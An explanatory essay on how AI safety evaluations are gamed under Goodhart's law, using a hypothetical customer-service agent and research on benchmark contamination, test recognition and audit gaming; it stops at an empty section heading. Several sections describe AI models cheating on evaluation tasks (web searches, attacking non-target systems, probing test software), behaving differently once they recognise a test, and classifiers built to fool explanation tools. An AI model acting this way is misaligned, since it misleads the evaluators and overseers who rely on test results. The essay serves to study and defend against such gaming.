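# Goodhart's law in AI safety evaluation: how perturbation tests, dashboards and incident taxonomies are gamed

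## What does it mean to game a safety evaluation?

To game a safety evaluation is to improve the recorded result without a matching improvement in safety, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once people gain from improving it. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was discussing monetary policy. Writers have since applied it to schools, hospitals, police forces and, more recently, artificial intelligence. It matters for AI safety because companies, customers and regulators mostly cannot observe directly whether a system is safe. They rely on evaluation artefacts, which are records offered as evidence of safety, such as test results, dashboards, incident counts and logs.

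### Four records at one company

A hypothetical company, Marrowby, runs an AI customer-service agent for an energy supplier. The agent is a language model with a few tools. It answers questions, looks up accounts, issues refunds and passes urgent calls to human staff.

Before each release, Marrowby's engineers run a perturbation test. They take 500 requests that call for a particular response (a stranger asks for somebody else's address, a customer reports smelling gas) and rewrite each one with typos, in a different tone, or with a false claim of authority. Then they check whether the agent still behaves safely. The release committee relies on the result, and the new version goes live on schedule if it passes.

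Once the agent is running, a safety dashboard shows weekly figures for wrong refunds, complaints and late handovers to staff. The energy supplier's managers watch it, and under their contract the supplier pays Marrowby a bonus when the figures stay below an agreed limit.

When something goes wrong, staff classify the event using an incident taxonomy, which is a set of categories and severity levels. Marrowby has to notify a regulator of any event rated "serious". Fewer serious events mean fewer investigations and a better reputation.

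Finally, the log covers the formal components, which are the parts named in the system's official description: the model's messages, its calls to approved tools, and the documented review steps. An outside auditor reads the log once a year, and Marrowby needs the auditor's certificate to bid for public contracts.

The committee, the supplier, the regulator and the auditor all essentially want to know how often this agent will harm somebody. Each settles for a record that Marrowby itself largely produces.

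### Two laws from the 1970s

In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for monetary aggregates, which are different ways of counting the money in an economy. A bank would pick an aggregate whose past relationship with incomes, and hence inflation, looked especially stable, and then try to control it. *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart's first-person account of the episode, reports that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975. The oil shock and a property bust could explain some of that, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, he stated as a law that an "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" in order to control something. He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line" and based it on limited observations. The bolder version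 that most people quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", was written by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell came to a similar view from evaluating social programmes. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He was claiming both that the indicator becomes less reliable and that the work it measures gets worse.

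Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. In Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to items on the final test. Police departments under pressure to solve more crimes left some complaints unrecorded, and during President Nixon's crackdown on crime, police downgraded offences to less serious classes. Campbell also observed that people trusted Chicago's census figures more than its voting figures, even though the vote was protected by elaborate precautions and the census by very few. He attributed this to the fact that jobs, money and power had always depended on the vote, while until recently nobody had used the census for political decisions.

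### The measure as goal plus discrepancy

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work with about the simplest model there could be:

M = G + ξ

Here M is the measure, G is the goal, and ξ is the discrepancy, which is everything that affects M but not G. At Marrowby, M might be the test score and G the agent's actual safety, while ξ would include luck and the agent's familiarity with the particular requests on the list. Anyone who picks systems with a high M gets some mixture of high G and high ξ.

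How much this matters depends on how safety (the goal, G) and the discrepancy (ξ) are distributed at the extremes. Suppose they are independent and both normally distributed. Then a system's expected safety is Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)) times its score, with both measured from their averages. If the variance of safety is three times that of the discrepancy, a system that scores 4 points above average is expected to be 3 points safer than average. The score overstates how safe the system is, but choosing high scorers still tends to select safer systems. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this the benign case. Among the very top scorers, the correlation between score and safety shrinks towards zero, but average safety still rises with the score.

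A high score becomes a poor guide to the goal when the discrepancy between them has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous values are unusual but not vanishingly rare. A very high score then most likely comes from a very large discrepancy. Majka and El-Mhamdi call Goodhart's law weak if the expected goal stays stuck below its maximum however high the measure climbs, and strong if the expected goal falls towards its minimum. In their example of the strong case, large discrepancies occur with small values of the goal, so pushing the measure up drives the goal towards zero. El-Mhamdi and Hoang define "strong" slightly differently, as a negative correlation between measure and goal among the top scores. They find this correlation when the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's.

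For a safety test, a heavy tail would mean that an easy trick can raise the score far more than making the model safer can. If the test counts only harmful answers, refusing every request is such a trick. It is still an open question whether real safety tests tend to have heavy tails, and Majka and El-Mhamdi leave measuring them in practice to future work.

The discrepancy can enter by several routes. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four, and use "regulator" for whoever acts on the measure:

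- Regressional: choosing by an imperfect measure also chooses noise. Marrowby releases the version with the best score, and part of that version's lead was luck.
- Extremal: the measure reaches values at which the old relationship no longer holds. Fewer harmful answers used to mean a safer agent, until one version reached zero by refusing to talk to people who smell gas.
- Causal: the regulator's own intervention breaks the link. Careful versions of the agent used to hand more calls to staff, so managers order more handovers, and the agent's judgement stays as it was.
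- Adversarial: somebody with different goals exploits the measure. Marrowby wants the bonus, and looks for whatever moves the dashboard most cheaply.

The adversarial variant includes the "cobra effect", named after a supposed episode in colonial India in which officials paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Manheim and Garrabrant write the agent's new goal as its old goal plus the regulator's metric. A contract that pays Marrowby according to dashboard figures adds those figures to Marrowby's goals in much the same way.

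### Why rewarded work draws effort from the rest

Measuring only some tasks can also change how people divide their time. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied a principal who hires an agent to do several things but can measure only some of them. One example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents feared they would give up encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills on the test.

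In the simplest version the agent splits effort between measured work t₁ and unmeasured work t₂, and the personal cost depends only on the total, C(t₁ + t₂). The principal pays a rate α₁ for the measured work and α₂ for the unmeasured. An agent who does some of both must earn the same from the last hour of each, so α₁ = α₂. But nobody can pay by results for work that nobody can measure, which makes α₂ zero. So α₁ has to be zero too. If the principal pays anything at all for test scores, every hour goes to test scores. Where the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best of the simple contracts they consider is a fixed wage with no bonus. (They assume that the agent will do a certain amount of work without one.)

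Marrowby's engineers are in the same position as the teachers. The score reflects the time they spend on the 500 listed requests, but not the time they spend on what the agent does when the refund tool fails halfway through a payment. The equivalent of a fixed wage would be a release decision that ignores the score, and a committee seems unlikely to agree to that.

The result depends a good deal on whether the two sorts of work compete. In a more general version of the model, the best rate of reward for measured work depends on B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂. B₁ and B₂ are what the principal gains from a little more measured and unmeasured work, C₂₂ is how fast the marginal cost of unmeasured work rises as the agent does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much extra measured work adds to that marginal cost. The reward should be weaker when C₁₂ is positive, because the two sorts of work compete, and stronger when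 it is negative, because each makes the other easier. Whether listed tests do harm therefore depends partly on an empirical question, which is whether training an agent on reworded requests also helps it with requests that nobody listed.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI models, with training in the role of the contract. In its model, the evaluation covers only some dimensions of quality, and a number λ between 0 and 1 measures how far the AI's behaviour follows the evaluation instead of the designer's real aims. If λ is 0.5, and the designer and the evaluation each give a weight of 1 to every dimension they count, the AI gives a covered dimension a weight of 1 but an uncovered one only 0.5, so it puts too little effort there. Adding tools makes this worse because tools interact in pairs, and five tools make 10 pairs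 while ten make 45. Unless the evaluation budget grows about as fast as the square of the number of tools, the covered share of quality shrinks towards zero. The proof requires that the evaluation miss something and that the AI respond at least partly to the evaluation, but both seem safe to assume for a general-purpose agent.

### Shifting effort and altering the measurement

Holmstrom and Milgrom mention in a footnote a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave pupils the answers to a statewide test of basic skills. Their scores no longer accurately measured even those basic skills. By contrast, when a teacher drops creative writing to drill arithmetic, the pupils miss out on writing, but their scores still accurately reflect how well they can do arithmetic.

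Gaming a safety evaluation can mean shifting effort towards whatever it measures, or altering the measurement itself by changing what enters the record or how someone classifies it. Wang and Huang draw a similar distinction for AI models between a "Goodhart regime" and a "Campbell regime". In the Campbell regime, a capable model produces work that is harder for its evaluator to assess. They conjecture, but have not proved, that models enter this regime above some threshold of capability. The names don't fit the history very well, since Campbell's own examples include both kinds of gaming.

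Preparing for listed tests mostly shifts effort towards those tests. Marrowby's agent does get better at the 500 requests, but the problem is with everything else it might be asked to do. In the extreme case, this preparation becomes the other kind of gaming, where an agent has memorised the expected answers, like the Greenville pupils.

Relabelling and partial logging both change the measurement without changing what happened. If the agent gives a woman's new address to her former partner and staff file this as a "customer complaint" instead of a "serious privacy breach", the regulator counts one fewer serious breach. If staff settle awkward cases by copying the agent's drafts into a private chat, the auditor sees a log of the formal components that is accurate and shows no problems, but leaves out the chat.

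One rough check is to recount the raw events under last year's rules. If the old, worse number returns, somebody has altered the measurement. If the improvement remains, it is real for what the evaluation measures, and the next question is what the evaluation leaves out. The check can't detect partial logging, because events that were never logged can't be recounted. Randomised and hidden tests mainly address shifted effort, while evaluators the company did not choose mainly address altered records.

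### When the model cheats

AI models can also cheat on the tasks that evaluators set them, which is a different problem from an organisation gaming its evaluator. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave five models cybersecurity tasks that required finding a hidden string of characters inside a simulated network. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching the goal through an action that is out of scope or against the rules, a definition that does not necessarily imply intent to deceive. All five models tried to cheat without being prompted to. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and GPT-5.5 in 11.4%. The rate was 9.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8%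 for Claude Mythos Preview.

Models cheated by searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems that were not the target, and probing the test software for the answer. When asked about this, they called it wrong less than half the time. The true rates of cheating may be higher than those reported, because AISI used an automated monitor that can miss cases. More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI takes this as a sign that training methods matter more than ability.

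None of this shows OpenAI or Anthropic gaming the institute. The models took the shortcuts during the test, and the companies did not help prepare the record. In a test of hacking ability, a successful cheat also makes a model look more capable, and so more dangerous, which is not what a company wants from a safety evaluation. AISI reviews transcripts by hand as well, and to its knowledge no cheat has made it into its published results. Cheating by models and gaming by companies would coincide if a company published a good safety score that its model had got by cheating.

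### Gaming without bad intent

Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) argue in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* that AI governance is unusually exposed to gaming because the same competitive pressures shape both the systems and the tests. Their example of deliberate gaming is Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed the car's performance while the test ran. A developer could build an AI system that does the same, but they add that a model may also come to optimise for test conditions without anyone telling it to. They think better tests only delay gaming, so they want oversight bodies to keep checking whether their own measures still work, use several measures instead of one combined score, and give every major evaluation framework an expiry date.

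The worry is reasonable, but Gasser and colleagues overstate it in two places. They describe models as adapting during the evaluation. A model may recognise a test and behave differently, but its weights normally stay fixed, so lasting adaptation mostly happens through training runs, which the developer partly controls. They also treat the decay of measures as inevitable, whereas in the formal work it depends on the discrepancy between the measure and the goal, and in the benign case a high score is still worth having.

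A benchmark score can rise without anyone planning it, because benchmarks can end up in the training data by accident. OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 technical report that this had happened with several standard benchmarks.

Choosing the version with the best test score can also make an agent look safer than it is. Suppose Marrowby builds 20 versions of its agent, all equally safe, each of which fails on 4% of requests in the long run. On a 500-request test, the average version fails 20 times, but results vary by chance, and the best of the 20 will typically fail only about 12 times, or 2.4%. The engineers release that version and report its test result accurately and in good faith, but its long-run failure rate is still 4%, the same as the other 19.

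Changing a definition can also game an evaluation. Marrowby's staff might narrow the "serious" category because it had been catching trivial events, and they might be right to. If they publish the count under both definitions, anyone who objects can honestly disagree with them about what should count as serious. If they publish only the new count and describe the fall as progress, they have improved the record without improving safety, even if everyone at Marrowby prefers the new definition.

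The pressure also comes from outside the organisation under evaluation. In *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart remarks that authorities who have set a target often want to show that it has worked, and may go easy on a regulated firm that they can see manipulating the outcome. The manager at the energy supplier who chose the dashboard figures and recommended them to the board has a similar reason not to look too hard when the figures improve.

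## How can a system pass the listed tests without becoming safer?

A listed test is one whose content or type the developer knows in advance. Marrowby's 500 requests are a listed test, because the company's own engineers wrote them and reuse them before every release. Suppose the agent fails 40 of them in March and only 5 in June. It may have become safer, but the engineers could also have got this result by training it on those same 500 requests, or on thousands much like them. The agent might detect that it is being tested and behave more safely than it does with real customers. Or somebody might have tried several wordings of each request and kept the one the agent handles best.

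### Training on the test items

Training makes a language model more likely to produce the text in its training data. If that data includes a test question and its answer, the model can learn that answer without getting better at similar questions. In a safety test, the question is a dangerous request and the answer is an approved response. This could easily happen by accident at Marrowby. When the agent fails on a request, the obvious fix is to add that request to the training data with a corrected response, and the engineers then test the agent on the same request the next quarter.

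*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) gives an idea of how much training on benchmark questions can raise a score. One copy of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on 15,000 ordinary worked problems, averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks (standard public tests). A second copy, trained on 10,000 such problems plus three full repetitions of the six benchmarks (13,735 samples in total), averaged 53.3%. A third, trained on 1.2 million ordinary samples, averaged 61.2%. Fewer than 4,000 leaked samples therefore produced more than half the improvement that came from over a million clean ones.

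Outside the laboratory, a well-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the bug and the code as it stood, and has to write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, and it became the standard measure of coding ability for new models. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons:

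- Many of the tests were faulty. OpenAI's reviewers audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned.
- Models had seen some of the problems in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix, or the exact wording of the problem, for certain tasks. The bugs and their fixes are public, so a developer could pick them up just by training on public code.

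The two faults make each other worse. If a test requires a detail missing from the description, a programmer working from it will almost certainly fail, while a model that has memorized the original fix can pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized roughly which version of the software introduced it.

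*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) estimates how much of a score depends on exposure of this kind. The experimenters gave four base models, which had completed only the first, general stage of training, a few solved examples and one test question, then let each model keep writing after it had answered. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test, in order and with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark, including the reference solutions and even a typo. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. When the experimenters marked every reproduced item as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0 to 76.5.

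The adjusted scores probably underrate ERNIE, since a model may well be able to solve some of the problems it has memorised. But a model can also benefit from having seen a question without reciting it, and this method would miss that.

Exposure also seems to occur in agents. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, while working on tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark, stated apparent rules from the hidden tests in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with one for its predecessor. One task asked for four-part harmony in the style of Bach but didn't specify the range of each voice. When the experimenters asked the model to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden test checks. Harmony textbooks include the usual ranges for choir voices, so the model may have partly guessed them. Guessing is a less plausible explanation for the result of an earlier audit, cited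 in the same paper, in which the model kept applying a hidden rule after the auditors had edited the task to contradict it.

These are all tests of ability, and there is less evidence for safety tests. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten safety filters, which are separate models that flag harmful requests. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was right on 91.0% of prompts from public collections, but on only 33.8% of 145 new prompts. The accuracy of Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B fell from 51.1% to 24.8%.

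Of these two drops, only Qwen3Guard's clearly reflects worse detection of harmful prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, against 10 of the new ones, so a filter that lets nearly everything through gets an inflated score on the public set. Calculating roughly from Young's totals, LlamaGuard caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones, which is no clear drop. Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and at most 36% of the harmful new ones. It may have done worse because the new prompts were harder, since they were subtler and no filter got more than 51% of them right. Young suspects that the public prompts were in some filters' training data, but accepts that the experiment cannot prove it.

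### Training on the type of task

A developer can train on examples similar to the test items without using the items themselves. Marrowby's engineers know that each of the 500 requests is a single reworded message, so they could generate 20,000 more like them and train the agent on those. The agent would get better at handling single messages, but probably no better at handling a conversation in which somebody builds trust over twenty minutes and then asks for a neighbour's address. Similarly, in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, teachers rewarded for test scores shift their effort toward what the tests measure.

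The model may also learn to detect alarming words instead of harmful intent. *Intent Laundering* (2026) finds that two widely used collections of harmful requests contain far more openly alarming language than real wrongdoers would use. A model trained on such requests can score well by refusing whenever the alarming words appear, which offers little protection against harmful requests phrased without them.

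In coding, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls such training "benchmaxxing" and distinguishes it from training on the test items themselves. One way to look for it is to change familiar tasks slightly. On 89 coding tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the originals but 62.5% after the experimenters changed the requirements or the starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The models may have over-prepared for the originals, but the changed tasks may also be harder. Without results from a model that nobody had prepared, we can't tell how much of the drop is due to preparation.

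Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, ran a similar check on safety. They gave five models 370 harmful requests from public benchmarks, along with four new versions of each: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. Models trained to refuse the standard wordings in particular should be safest on those, but these models mostly were not. Only six of the 20 comparisons between a new version and the standard one showed a statistically significant difference, and in five of those the model was safer with the new version. In the sixth, GPT-4o-mini gave harmful help with 7.6% of the standard requests and 13.5% of the Chinese ones.

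Responses to individual requests were much less stable than the averages. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of requests that got a safe response in the standard wording got an unsafe one in at least one other version. Random variation alone does not explain this, because when two of the models received the standard wording five times, at settings that minimized variation, no safe response turned unsafe. The models also refused 6% to 18% of harmless requests in at least one new version after answering the original. So these models seem to be sensitive to wording in general, and a test with one wording per request will miss many failures even if nobody has prepared for the test. The models in this experiment (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 among them) are now fairly old, and newer ones may be steadier.

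Car makers offer a clearer example. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, introduced a test for crashes that involve only the front corner of a car. The driver's side of the car hits a barrier at 40 miles an hour, and the barrier overlaps 25% of the car's width. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that by 2016 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and that nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating.

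IIHS then took seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings and crashed them on the passenger side. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating there. Three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal, and the Toyota RAV4 poor. The crash pushed the RAV4's structure up to 13 inches further into the cabin on the passenger side than on the driver's side, and the door came open. *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses* (Mueller and Nolan, 2016), the conference paper on these crashes, attributes the difference between the two sides mainly to this kind of intrusion. The Subaru Forester looked the same on both sides with its bumper covers off, but its passenger side would still have been rated only marginal.

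IIHS says it had encouraged manufacturers to strengthen the driver's side first if that let them fix more cars quickly, since every car has a driver and many have no passenger. The manufacturers were therefore hardly cheating, but a family that bought a RAV4 because of its rating would probably have assumed the rating covered both front seats.

### Recognising the test

Testing a system with altered inputs can fail because those inputs can look artificial. Dylan Slack and colleagues demonstrated this in the 2020 paper *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. LIME and SHAP are tools for explaining a classifier's individual decisions, such as a decision that a defendant is likely to reoffend. They make many altered copies of the defendant's record and observe how the decision changes. If altering the defendant's race changes the decision, the tool reports that race mattered. But many of the altered records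 have combinations of features that no real person would have.

Slack and colleagues trained a detector to tell real records from altered ones, and built a classifier around it:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real record, and ψ(x) otherwise

Here f decides by race alone and ψ decides by some innocuous feature. The system judged every real person by race, but the explanation tools mostly sampled the behaviour of ψ, so they usually identified the innocuous feature as the basis for its decisions. The system was built as a demonstration, and it works on the same principle as Volkswagen's emissions software.

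Marrowby's test might be just as easy to recognise. Perhaps all 500 requests come from an account called "Test Customer", which has never bought any gas. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) argues that training pressure alone can produce the same behaviour, even if nobody writes a detector, because training that rewards care in situations that look like a test, and shortcuts elsewhere, will favour a model that distinguishes the two.

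*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure the resulting gap. It compares P_T, the rate at which a model shows some behaviour under test-like conditions, with P_D, the rate on the same tasks under conditions like those of ordinary use. The Evaluation Differential is P_T − P_D. In the paper's example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and the developer claims that it will scheme in no more than 10% of cases in use. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25%, so the claim is false even though the test result is accurate.

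They also prove that an average score cannot reveal the differential. Suppose one model behaves safely in every test-like case and unsafely in every ordinary one, while another behaves safely half the time in both. An evaluation that draws half its cases from each setting will give both models 50%, although the differential is 100 points for the first and zero for the second. Running more cases doesn't help. Most real evaluations are probably worse than the proof assumes, because few of their cases look like ordinary use.

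If a model did something dangerous in a test, it is capable of doing it, however large the differential between test conditions and real use. But a large differential makes estimates of how often it will do so in use less reliable, and a claim that the rate stays below some limit may be wrong. When nobody can construct realistic conditions of use for comparison, Vishwarupe and colleagues want evaluators to report the differential as undetermined.

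There is good evidence that current models often recognise tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic looked inside its models for signs that they represented the situation as an evaluation. It found such signs in about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and 16% of cases in a destructive-coding test, but in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

It is less clear whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. Some experiments support an effect. In one by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, a model took more covert actions when experimenters suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and fewer when they introduced such reasoning. In another, researchers trained models on documents that described how evaluations work.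 The models then scored as safer on safety benchmarks without ever mentioning that they might be in a test, so reading a model's reasoning may not reveal the problem.

*SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, shows how hard it is to interpret a correlation between suspicion of a test and safe behaviour. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% of those in which it did not. Suspicion may have made the model careful, or obvious hazards may have caused both the suspicion and the caution. Suspicion also doesn't always lead to caution. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be the "correct" behaviour, but concluded that it was probably expected to pour the liquid, and poured it.

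A test can still be useful when the system suspects it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. If a message about a smell of gas makes Marrowby's agent suspect a test, a real customer's message about gas will too, so the test still predicts what the agent will do. But no real customer has an account called "Test Customer". If that name makes the agent suspicious, it may behave differently in the test than it would with real customers.

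### Choosing the version that scores best

An organisation can also improve its score without changing the system or its training if it can influence which version of the content the evaluator scores. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) analyses this for platforms that recommend content, such as video sites. Regulators in Britain and the European Union increasingly accept numerical scores as evidence that such platforms comply with safety law. But a platform can show the same harmful video with a different thumbnail or caption, or the same hateful post in a milder paraphrase, and an automatic detector may rate one version as far more harmful than the other.

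In the model, the auditor publishes a list of all the versions and sorts them into semantic classes. Versions belong to the same class if they have the same meaning for the purposes of the audit, as "I hate women" and "I despise women" do. Each version v has a detector score m(v) between 0 and 1. It also has a true harm h(v), which is either 0 or 1 and is the same throughout its class. The platform decides what share x_v of its recommendations goes to each version. The audit score M and the harmful share H are then

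M(x) = Σ x_v · m(v)

H(x) = Σ x_v · h(v)

and the auditor accepts any deployment in which M is no higher than a published budget.

A short proof shows that a platform can game this audit score, lowering it without reducing harm. Suppose two versions in the same class have different detector scores. A platform that recommends only the higher-scoring version can switch to recommending only the lower-scoring one. The audit score M then falls, but the harm H does not change.

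Burnat and Davidson illustrate the size of the problem with an invented catalogue of four harmless items and three harmful classes, each with an original and an altered version. In one harmful class, the original scores 0.85 and the altered version 0.10. If the audit budget is 0.10, the platform can devote every recommendation to that altered version. The auditor measures 0.10 and accepts an entirely harmful deployment. It is also the most profitable deployment the budget allows, because harmful content earns the platform more in this catalogue.

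The repair is to score each version as if it were the worst version in its class. The altered version now scores 0.85, and a deployment made up entirely of harmful content would score at least that much and fail. With a budget of 0.10, the platform earns the most by recommending only a harmless item that scores exactly 0.10. The harmful share drops from 100% to zero, and the platform's earnings drop from 0.76 to 0.62 on the catalogue's arbitrary scale.

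The zero is not a guarantee, since it depends on what happens to be profitable. With a budget of 0.20, the platform's best option includes 7.4% harmful recommendations. What the auditor can guarantee is an upper limit. Let α be the lowest worst-version score of any harmful class, which in this catalogue is 0.85. Every harmful recommendation then adds at least α to the total, so M is at least α · H, and

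H(x) ≤ M(x) / α

A budget of 0.10 therefore limits the harmful share to 0.10 / 0.85, or about 12%, whatever the platform's goal. In this catalogue the share could not exceed about 6%, because the harmless items also use up some of the budget.

The limit depends on the demanding assumptions that the auditor has sorted and labelled the classes correctly and that the platform cannot invent new versions missing from the list. If the auditor has made mistakes, the formula needs an extra term for the largest share of recommendations that the platform could place on mislabelled versions. A low average error rate doesn't make this term small, because a platform could give all its recommendations to the one harmful version that the auditor had labelled harmless. The detector also has to catch at least one version in every harmful class. If the worst version of some harmful class scored only 0.05,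 a budget of 0.20 would give a limit of 400% on the harmful share, which rules nothing out.

A milder fix would be to use each class's average score. This also stops the platform from gaining by switching versions, but it lets more harm through. With a budget of 0.20, the most profitable deployment would be 14.6% harmful, about twice as much as under the worst-version rule. Burnat and Davidson prove that the worst-version score is the mildest rule that treats a whole class alike and never scores a version below what the detector gave it.

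Across 500 randomly generated catalogues, the most profitable deployment at a budget of 0.20 was on average 100% harmful under direct scoring and 11.6% harmful under the worst-version rule. But the data are synthetic, and every harmful item has a low-scoring, slightly more profitable twin. The results show what a platform could do if such twins were common, but nobody has measured how common they are on a real platform.

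Marrowby could also apply the worst-version rule to perturbation tests by grouping the rewordings of each request and counting the whole group as a failure if the agent fails any of them. Results from Zhou and colleagues suggest how much difference this would make. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful help with 14.9% of requests in the standard wording, but with 27.8% in at least one of the five versions. The failure rate can rise but never fall as testers add wordings, so it makes sense to compare two systems only if they faced the same ones.

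Test results also depend on the instructions given to the grader, which is often a second language model that judges whether a response is harmful. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tried 12 sets of instructions with the same judge, and the measured rate of harmful responses from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Across the six models in the experiment, rewording the instructions without changing their structure or framing accounted for most of the variation. A company that was free to choose the instructions after seeing the results could cut its reported harmful-response rate by more than half without changing the model.

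### When preparing for a test makes a system safer

Preparing for tests is still worthwhile, and publishing a test is a fairly effective way to get people to fix what it measures. Drivers did become safer in front-corner crashes, which was the purpose of the IIHS test. IIHS responded to its 2016 results by adding a passenger-side test in 2017, and Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test* reports that five of seven small SUVs earned a good rating in a later round.

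Sometimes the improvement also spreads beyond the test. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, describes how Berkeley researchers trained models to reason about security while writing code. The researchers used only Python problems, but the models also wrote more secure code in C, C++, JavaScript and Go.

The RAV4, on the other hand, shows how narrow an improvement can be. IIHS also put the RAV4 and one other car through an older and easier test on the passenger side, in which the barrier overlaps 40% of the front. Both did well. Becky Mueller, the engineer who led the study, pointed out that countries where people drive on the left run this older test on the other side of the car, so manufacturers who sell worldwide have to strengthen both. IIHS was the only organisation that ran the 25% test. The RAV4 was strong on the passenger side in the crash for which somebody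 tested that side, and weak in the one for which nobody did. (For roof strength, Mays reports for Cars.com, IIHS picks the side at random.)

To find out which kind of improvement Marrowby has made, an evaluator could keep the March version of the agent and give both versions two further sets of 500 requests. One set would contain fresh requests of the same kinds as the listed ones. The other would cover dangers that are not on the list, such as a refund tool that fails halfway through a payment. The failure rates might look like this:

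| Requests | March version | June version |
|---|---|---|
| The 500 listed requests | 8% | 1% |
| Fresh requests of the same kinds | 10% | 6% |
| Dangers not on the list | 12% | 12% |

In this invented example, the agent improved by 7 percentage points on the listed requests and by 4 points on fresh ones, so a bit more than half of the improvement is real for requests of those kinds. It did not improve on other dangers. The March results show that the fresh requests were slightly harder to begin with, so somebody who tested only the June version might have wrongly blamed gaming for the whole gap between 1% on the listed requests and 6% on the fresh ones.

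Much of the published evidence lacks a March version. Young's comparison of public and new prompts has none, and neither does the comparison of original and modified coding tasks, which is why both leave so much room for argument. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, similarly argues that a symptom such as sensitivity to prompt format is not enough to show which of Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants of Goodhart's law is at work, and that researchers need separate evidence of the mechanism. For training on test items, such evidence might be a model reproducing a test question, including a typo, that was not in its prompt.

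Fresh requests do not help if the agent recognises tests, because it can recognise a new test as easily as an old one. The evaluator would have to send the same requests through ordinary-looking accounts, mixed in with real traffic, and see whether the failure rate changes. To prevent Marrowby from choosing wordings that its agent handles well, somebody else could choose them, or the evaluator could count only the result for the worst wording. A held-out test, which the developer does not see until the evaluator uses it, makes the first two routes harder but does not stop the agent from recognising tests. The remaining check is to monitor what happens to real customers after the release, but the energy supplier relies on Marrowby's dashboard for that.

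## How can a safety dashboard improve while safety does not?

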